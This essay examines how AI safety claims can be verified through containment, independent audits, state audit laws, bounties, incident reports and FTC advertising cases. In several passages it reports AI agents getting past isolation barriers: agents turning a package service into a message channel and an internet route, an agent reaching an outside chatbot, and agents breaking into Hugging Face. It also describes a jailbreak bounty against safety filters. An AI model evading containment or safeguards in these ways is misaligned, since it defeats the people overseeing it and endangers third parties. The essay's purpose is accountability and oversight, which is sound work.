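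OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that an assurance case would have to defend, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises them. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour. The case for staff use therefore needs more than the argument that was sound for the research stage.

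A containment claim can fail when its barriers share a weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they used an internal service for storing software packages both as a message board and to reach the internet. A safety case that treated the two barriers as independent would have overstated the protection, as would multiplying their failure probabilities.

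On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. The incident refuted the claim that the agent had no route to the internet, supported the claim that monitors would notice an escape, and showed a weakness in OpenAI's ability to respond. The company has since added automatic stops and a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

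It is less clear whether internal challenge works at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about security months before the July incident. The executives replied that tests had to proceed quickly so the company could release its models on time. These warnings came before the dissent reports and vetoes, so they don't show that the new procedure fails. But the people with vetoes are also senior leaders of the company, so they may face the same pressure to release on time.

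Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them, and Wang had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts. They acknowledge that accounts of what happened differ, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute. If they are right about the fear, dissent reports will be least candid when the doubts are most serious. Staff at Transluce and the three other outside organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* will be less exposed to this pressure, because their jobs don't depend on the executives whose decisions they examine.

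## Independent auditors and the laws that create them

OpenAI invited its outside assessors voluntarily. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and in September California passed laws on who may do such work. Companies covered by the Illinois law still choose and pay their auditors.

### From a task force to an institute

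*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report that defined verifiable claims, left open how third parties could audit AI systems and who would fund the audits. It recommended a task force to study both questions.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed a proposal they had first published in 2019. A government would set a target, such as a maximum crash rate for self-driving cars, and license private firms to regulate developers so that they meet it. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would write the detailed rules and inspect its clients. Competition for clients would give the firms a reason to find better and cheaper methods than a government department might.

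Developers could pick the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to monitor results and withdraw licences from regulators whose clients miss the target. That works only for harms that happen often enough to measure. Suppose two private regulators each have ten clients for five years. One keeps the risk of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000 per client per year, and the other allows 1 in 100. The first has a 95 per cent chance of having no catastrophes in that time, and the second has a 61 per cent chance, so the government could easily renew the licence of a regulator whose clients are ten times as dangerous. Results would be a better guide for a lending tool that makes thousands of decisions a month, if someone had first decided which error rates to compare.

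*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, also proposes relying on private firms, but they would examine a company's practices as well as its results. Auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify what the leading developers claim about safety and security. The lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that studies and promotes such audits. Several contributors work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organisations would gain work if audits became common.

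### Four levels of assurance

Independent audits can differ greatly in what they establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Access and assumptions | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, as the best of current practice |
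| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more confidential information and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and processes | The same, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | The auditor takes the least on trust | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

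Suppose a company claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it. At AAL-1, an auditor might repeat the tests on one model supplied by the company. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and compare a year of test reports with records of the company's computing use, which could reveal a training run for a model that nobody tested. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out training runs missing from those records. That would require accounting for everything a large developer's chips have done, and nobody yet has a practical way to do so.

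The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the most capable. It also calls for companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research into the top two levels and run early pilots. Until that work succeeds, even a favourable audit will leave some possibility that the company deceived the auditor, and auditors should acknowledge this in their reports.

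### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) presents the annual independent audit as a significant step beyond those laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise describes a shift from transparency to verification.

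The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to retain an auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result.

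The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. This access could support something close to an AAL-2 audit, depending on how disputes over what is necessary are resolved.

The Act requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports only whether the company has "substantially complied" with this and related duties. The developer writes the framework and chooses its own thresholds for deciding when a model's abilities are dangerous. As a result, an audit could make a more careful company look worse than a less careful one. Suppose one company promises to run ten specific tests on every model and another promises to run "appropriate" tests. If the first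 runs only nine, its auditor may have to report a deviation, while the second could run three and receive a clean report.

The Act offers some protection against this. The framework is public, so critics can compare companies' promises, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. But a finding that a company kept its promises does not establish that the promises were good enough.

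Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit. The Act also entitles state officials only to a redacted report, so they may have to trust the company's reasons for the redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

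A company that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Bad publicity may therefore be a stronger reason to comply than the penalty.

### Rules for auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set up a framework for organisations that assess AI and a registry of AI auditors (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

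SB 813 creates the official status of "independent verification organisation" (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for this status, what expertise and independence they need, and what should cause them to lose it. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings.

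The bill was originally much closer to Hadfield and Clark's market. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves early versions, in which the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury could have defended itself by showing that one of these bodies had certified the model. Lawmakers then weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut, and later removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case.

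Legal protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to choose the easiest certifier, to the detriment of anyone their models injured. Without it, victims are better off, but developers have less reason to join a voluntary scheme. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification, as the bill's source.

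Lawmakers also changed the definition of an audit. In an earlier version, an audit checked whether an AI system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. In the final version, it checks the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply. An auditor could therefore complete an audit by examining a company's procedures without testing its model.

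AB 1405 covers anyone who sells such audits. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct covered audits. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods in both directions, so the final law is weaker than that proposal where auditors face an obvious temptation. It still has a general ban on interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement.

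### Virginia's study

Virginia has only commissioned a study. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) gives the bill's effective date as 1 July 2026. The commission has a budget of $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

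Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) describes the commission's task as recommending legislation to license auditors. Under the text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), however, the commission has to consider licensing only if it first recommends a framework. The Coalition advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills and has an interest in presenting the three states' measures as a single advance. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress had urged Virginia to reject HB 797 as a mandatory scheme that would add complexity "without clear evidence" of better protection. That objection doesn't apply to a study, which could look for such evidence.

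| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue above $500 million | An independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want official IVO status | The state must set criteria for designating IVOs | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling a covered AI audit | Registration and independence rules | 1 January 2029 |
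| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | A study of whether to create a framework | 1 November 2026 |

The first Illinois audits can begin on the day California's criteria for auditors are due, a year before California's registry has to open. No one has yet done an audit under any of these laws. But Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", because she expects California to build requirements on the framework it now has.

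### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

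The companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, so Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is slightly unfair to summarise the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Under the accord, a company could hire either a firm with no previous ties to it or one that had helped to design the controls under review.

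Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms. The objection is still sound, and anyone can confirm it by checking the accord for a definition. Desai's interest matters more in judging the proposed remedy of requiring qualifications. This would exclude incompetent auditors, but could also exclude small research groups that understand AI models well and have never sought accreditation.

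Congress has not passed a law requiring audits equivalent to those in Illinois's Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but it is a discussion draft, dated 2 June, and has no legal force. If a federal law did require equivalent audits, Illinois could allow developers to satisfy its own Act by complying with that law.

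### When the audited company pays

Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct financial pressure on auditors. But an auditor that wants to keep a client still has a strong reason to please it. An auditor that expects a contract worth $2 million a year to continue for another four years stands to lose $8 million if the client replaces it after a critical report.

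The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that changed this. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The new system led to far fewer false passes, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck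 than judgements about a company's safety culture.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job, so that no company could choose a lenient one. The memo presents this partly as a response to recent Supreme Court decisions that, it argues, have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. Private auditors would do the technical work under government oversight.

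The Gujarat results are a good reason to try neutral assignment, but the clearinghouse would be voluntary. Developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join and pay its fees, much as New York employers with poor results could keep them private. A federal clearinghouse might also face the same political pressure as the agencies it is meant to supplement.

An auditor can depend on the company it investigates for tools as well as money. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR examined what they had done. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and a model from the same family as the agents that took part in the attack.

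Despite receiving free credits, METR reported the unflattering finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack. But models from the same family could share blind spots, and on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, using the same model family limits the audit's overall grade to 1 out of 3. METR could have reduced the risk of shared blind spots by having another company's model review a sample of the same records, although OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process confidential records.

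Defenders of the usual system point to accountancy, where companies have long paid their own auditors. The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps auditors honest and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But reputation didn't prevent that failure, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect accounting firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a comparable "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation, and recommends urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Neither Illinois nor the White House accord provides such a body. California comes closer, because its agency will be able to withdraw IVO status or remove an auditor from its registry.

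### Finding auditors and agreeing on standards

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience employing or contracting with frontier safety experts. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist.

A British government study in 2024 estimated that 524 firms offered AI assurance in Britain, of which 84 specialised in it. Far fewer could judge whether a leading developer's tests for biological weapons skills were adequate, and many of the people who could do so have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Rules on independence therefore shrink an already small pool. Illinois eases the shortage by allowing an auditor to hire experts, so an accounting firm could examine governance while specialists examined the model.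 *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends consortia for the same reason. The Illinois law also covers only a small number of very large companies, so the state needs only a few good teams by 2028.

The lack of standards will be harder to fix. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed rules about what counts as revenue. The closest equivalent for AI, according to the Transparency Coalition, is a voluntary risk management framework that NIST, the American standards agency, released in 2023. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, adds in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. An official standard could make matters worse if it turned a poor benchmark into a legal requirement.

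California brings together working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the systems best, but they also share an interest in standards that their employers already meet, so the state needs enough other experts in the groups to notice if the engineers favor such standards. The accountants' professional body, AICPA, has not waited for governments. Desai describes a service it offers jointly with the certification company AIUC, which combines an established examination of security controls with technical tests of AI agents.

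### Results that expire

An AI system may change within a week of being audited, whereas a company's accounts for a past year stay the same after the auditor signs them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. For example, an auditor might conclude that an agent can't send company files to outsiders as long as it has no internet access. If the company later connected the agent to the internet, customers could no longer rely on that finding, even if the report was recent.

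Frequent tests reduce the problem. The joint offering from AICPA and AIUC includes quarterly tests. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time and the next test is sure to detect it, quarterly tests leave it undiscovered for six weeks on average, compared with six months for annual ones. An auditor could shorten the gap further by monitoring a system continuously, but this would require a permanent connection to it. That connection would create a new security risk and usually leave the company in control of the data the auditor receives.

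Some audit findings stay accurate longer than others. If a company's head of safety has the power to stop a release, that will probably still be true after three model updates. An Illinois audit concentrates on frameworks and controls, so it may stay useful for most of a year, but it reveals less about the model people are using. Illinois requires only the annual audit, while *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests combining occasional deep reviews of governance with automated checks of the parts that change quickly, and starting a new review after a major release or serious incident.

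### Fairness is mostly outside these schemes

The new laws would give little help to a job applicant who suspects that software rejected her unfairly. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes human control. A biased hiring tool could reject a million people without meeting that definition. Virginia's study concerns standards for preventing "personal injury and property damage", which do not include the loss of a job offer.

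California's laws are broader in principle, because their definition of an audit covers the controls a company needs to comply with any state law, which would include the ban on job discrimination. But an employer doesn't have to commission such an audit, and an auditor who approved the employer's controls would not have measured how often the tool rejected qualified people from each group.

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor might investigate unequal error rates as a form of unreliable behaviour, but the paper's summary doesn't list discrimination or dataset quality as a separate concern. The paper concentrates on the most capable models, and the health algorithm that underestimated black patients' needs was far less capable than those.

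The argument for this focus is that a catastrophe can't be undone, discrimination law already gives some victims a remedy, and a small pool of auditors can't examine everything. The argument against it is that people encounter ordinary systems every day. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The group's example of a scheme that went wrong is New York City's law on hiring audits, whose scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A scheme for fairness audits would therefore need both broad coverage and a way to stop companies from deciding that it didn't apply to them.

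### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act covers much of what the American laws omit, including data quality and bias in high-risk systems. Before sale, these systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit, the developer does this check itself, then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system.

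Outside bodies have a larger role in two areas. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation approved by a government to do such assessments, if the developer hasn't fully applied official standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an outside check. The developer chooses and pays the notified body, so the problem of payment exists in Europe too. The European rules on expiry go further than those in Illinois, because a developer must repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system, and a notified body's certificates last no more than four or five years. Like Article 10, these duties won't apply to hiring tools before December 2027.

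A rejected job applicant in Paris will be covered by a law that addresses bias in hiring software, but usually no independent auditor will have checked the software. The independent audits that Illinois will require of the largest AI developers won't have to cover bias.

The Digital Services Act is a closer European parallel to the Illinois audit. It requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It bars auditors who have sold the platform other related services in the previous 12 months, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Illinois has neither rule. Stan reports that the EU also appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026 to a scientific panel that can alert its AI Office to serious risks from the most capable AI models. The companies can't replace these experts because the EU appoints them, but the experts advise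 the regulator and don't audit each developer every year.

Britain has chosen to develop a profession of AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) plans a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI, a description of the skills they need and an account of the information companies should give them. It leaves formal certification for later and sets aside £11 million for new assurance methods. This avoids the problem in Illinois, which demands audits before anyone has agreed how to do them. But firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to hire them, and a company with an unfavourable result can still keep it private.

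## Bounties, incident reports and laws against misleading claims

A company that keeps an unfavourable audit private may still face scrutiny from people it didn't hire. Bounties pay outsiders to find flaws. Incident reports record harm that a system has caused or nearly caused. Consumer protection law lets a regulator ask what evidence a company had for its advertisements.

### Paying strangers to find flaws

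Software companies have long offered "bug bounties" to people who report security holes. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended that AI developers offer similar bounties for reports of bias and safety problems. Until then, journalists and campaigners had uncovered much of the known bias, and a user who noticed a fault could do little except complain on social media.

The developer normally decides which system people may attack, what counts as a flaw, how much each level of severity pays, and when the finder may publish. Brundage and colleagues warn that a badly specified bounty can draw skilled people into unimportant work. They also point out that a developer may have no ready fix for a bias, though it usually has one for a security hole. They would sometimes pay for the finding even without a fix, because users benefit from an accurate description of a fault.

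Twitter ran an early bias bounty at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021. It covered a program that cropped photographs for previews by predicting where people would look first. Twitter had already found that the program somewhat favoured white people over black people and women over men, and had begun to phase it out. For the bounty, Twitter published the code and gave entrants about a week. Judges awarded points for the kind of harm, its severity, its likelihood, the number of people affected and the entrant's case that the harm mattered.

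Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see which changes raised the program's score. Faces that looked younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned tended to score higher. Other winners found that the program often cropped out people with white hair and favoured Latin over Arabic script. For $7,000 in prizes, the bounty revealed problems with age and script that Twitter's own tests of race and sex could not have found. Twitter's new owner dismissed most of the team behind the bounty in November 2022, before it could become routine.

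A later bounty, on safety rather than bias, gives better evidence of how much an unsuccessful search can show. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past filters meant to stop its model Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Entrants needed a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. In two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded.

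In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge on a revised version that refused fewer harmless questions. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The first version may have been harder to break, so the second result doesn't prove that the first group missed something. But it does show that the first round, a few months earlier, was not enough to conclude that this kind of filter was secure.

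### What an unclaimed bounty is worth

One repeatable difference between groups is enough to refute a claim of no bias, however many other searches were unsuccessful. Kulynych tested many faces because a single odd result would not have shown a pattern.

An unsuccessful search for serious bias is only weak evidence that a system has none. Suppose a system has a serious bias and each of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If they search independently, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them miss it. Someone who initially put the probability of the bias at 50 per cent should still put it at 27 per cent after the search finds nothing. If the searchers all copy the same few techniques from each other, an unsuccessful search is even weaker evidence.

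An unclaimed bounty also can't give a failure rate. The 3/n bound for a test without failures assumes a random sample of cases, whereas bounty hunters try whatever they think will earn money. They may also lack the access they need. Researchers found the health algorithm's racial bias because they could compare its scores with medical records, and a thousand people typing in imaginary patients would probably have missed it. A company that cites an unclaimed bounty should therefore publish the rules, the reward, the number of people who took part and what they could see.

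### Counting incidents

Brundage and colleagues define an AI incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour that causes harm or could cause it. A developer that discloses an incident suffers the bad publicity alone, while its competitors also learn from it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a neutral body that would collect reports in confidence and remove the names. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had already started a public database, for which volunteers and contractors gathered publicly known incidents.

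Incident reports can refute a claim that something never happens, and they give auditors ideas for what to test. They can't establish how often a system fails, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Comparing two systems by their incident reports requires knowing how much each was used and what share of its failures people reported. Suppose people report 40 incidents involving chatbot A, which handled 100 million conversations, and 10 involving chatbot B, which handled 5 million. A has four times as many reports, but B's rate is five times as high, at 2 reports per million conversations compared with 0.4. If people reported half of A's failures and only a tenth of B's, the true failure rates are 0.8 and 20 per million, and B's is 25 times as high. A rise in reports can similarly mean that the system got worse, that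 more people used it, or that reporting became easier.

Airline safety figures avoid the first difficulty by dividing accidents by flights or hours flown. For AI, the equivalent of flights or hours would be a count of conversations or decisions, broken down by type because a request for a poem carries less risk than a question about a child's medicine.

### What the EU and California require

Two laws now require some incident reports. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

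| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable models | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
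| In effect | Mainly from December 2027 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 |

The definitions of a reportable incident differ even more than the deadlines. In the EU, a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejected women could therefore qualify in the EU, but not under California's SB 53. That law covers injuries or deaths from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might not meet any of these conditions.

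Neither law has yet produced figures that the public could use. California's emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary starting on 1 January 2027, but the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Under the EU law, reports go to regulators, who don't have to publish each one. Neither law requires a count of how often models are used alongside the count of incidents, so the first Californian summary won't show whether one year's models failed more often than another's.

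### Evidence before advertising

Regulators can also act before anyone reports an injury if a company has advertised a claim it can't support. In the United States, the main authority is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC (1983) set out how it enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and a year later it explained what evidence advertisers need.

Under the later policy, an objective claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for making it. The FTC (1984) reasoned that consumers would rely less on a claim if they knew it had no such basis. A company therefore breaks the law if it makes a claim before it has the evidence, even if the claim turns out to be true, although the agency may decide that such a case isn't worth bringing. American lawyers call this duty substantiation. If a company says its AI system is unbiased, the FTC can win by showing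 that the company had no adequate evidence for the claim, without having to prove that the system is biased.

The amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A company that advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have at least the tests it refers to.

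### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software, which its parent company built into home security products. On its website, IntelliVision promised "zero gender or racial bias" and attributed this to training on millions of faces. It also told trade customers that the software was among the most accurate on the market.

According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company had no tests that supported these claims. It had submitted its algorithms to the standards agency NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Anyone could have compared the company's website with NIST's published results, which show that the algorithms' error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth, and that the algorithms weren't in the top 100 on one measure of accuracy. The training images showed about 100,000 people, not millions,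 and software had generated extra variants of them.

The FTC didn't choose among the several meanings of "unbiased" in its case against IntelliVision, and Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025, argued that it didn't need to. In a statement published with the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), he wrote that the meaning of bias is open to philosophical and political dispute, and that unequal error rates aren't necessarily the best definition. But IntelliVision claimed "zero bias" without defining bias, so in his view it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation of the claim. A reasonable customer could take it to mean equal error rates, which the software didn't have.

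IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025, with no fine. For 20 years the company may not claim that its face recognition is accurate or unbiased unless it already has "competent and reliable testing", which means objective tests by qualified people using methods that experts accept. It must also keep records of how many images and people each test used, any demographic information collected, and any results that contradict the claim. IntelliVision may still sell software that makes more mistakes with some groups than others, as long as it doesn't misrepresent the difference.

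### Workado and the 98 per cent detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, writers and students. It advertised 98.3 per cent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado didn't train or adjust the model, and never tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. The advertised 98.3 per cent was a real result from the students' tests, but it applied only to academic writing. The students also published results for other writing, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5 per cent and it recognised only 53.2 per cent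 of the AI-written texts.

The FTC was also careless with the numbers. When it announced the case in April 2025, it gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53 per cent, and an official said it "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2 per cent is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, not its overall accuracy. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96 per cent of the human ones, whereas a coin toss would have cleared half. Workado's claim was still badly wrong. A student worried about a false accusation and a teacher trying to catch cheats need different numbers, and neither the advertisement nor the announcement included both.

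The FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order. It bars Workado from making claims about such products without competent and reliable evidence, and requires the company to keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado must also describe its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. When the FTC announced the case, each violation of a final order could cost up to $53,088.

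### Pieces and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is something the model made up. At least four large Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data.

To support that claim under the 3/n bound, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, this would take one clinician 10,000 hours, or about five working years. The company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to sample. But someone also had to decide what made a hallucination "severe", and a narrow enough definition could make almost any system meet the target.

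The state's investigation found the figures "likely inaccurate", according to the Texas Attorney General's 2024 settlement announcement. The announcement doesn't give a better estimate or explain how investigators reached that conclusion, so outsiders can't judge how far off the figures were. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the announcement misrepresented the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

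The settlement carried no financial penalty. Pieces agreed to explain what the accuracy figures in its advertising mean and how it calculates them, and to tell hospitals how its products could cause harm. This may be more useful to a hospital than a fine, because the hospital can then check whether the company counts a wrong dose, for example, as a "severe" error.

### Does liability reward vagueness?

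The FTC acted against IntelliVision and Workado because they made claims that someone could check. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to say "we are committed to responsible AI" and publish no figures. The 1984 policy covers only objective claims, and the FTC has long declined to pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. If enforcement leads companies to replace false numbers with empty phrases, customers will avoid being deceived without learning anything about the products.

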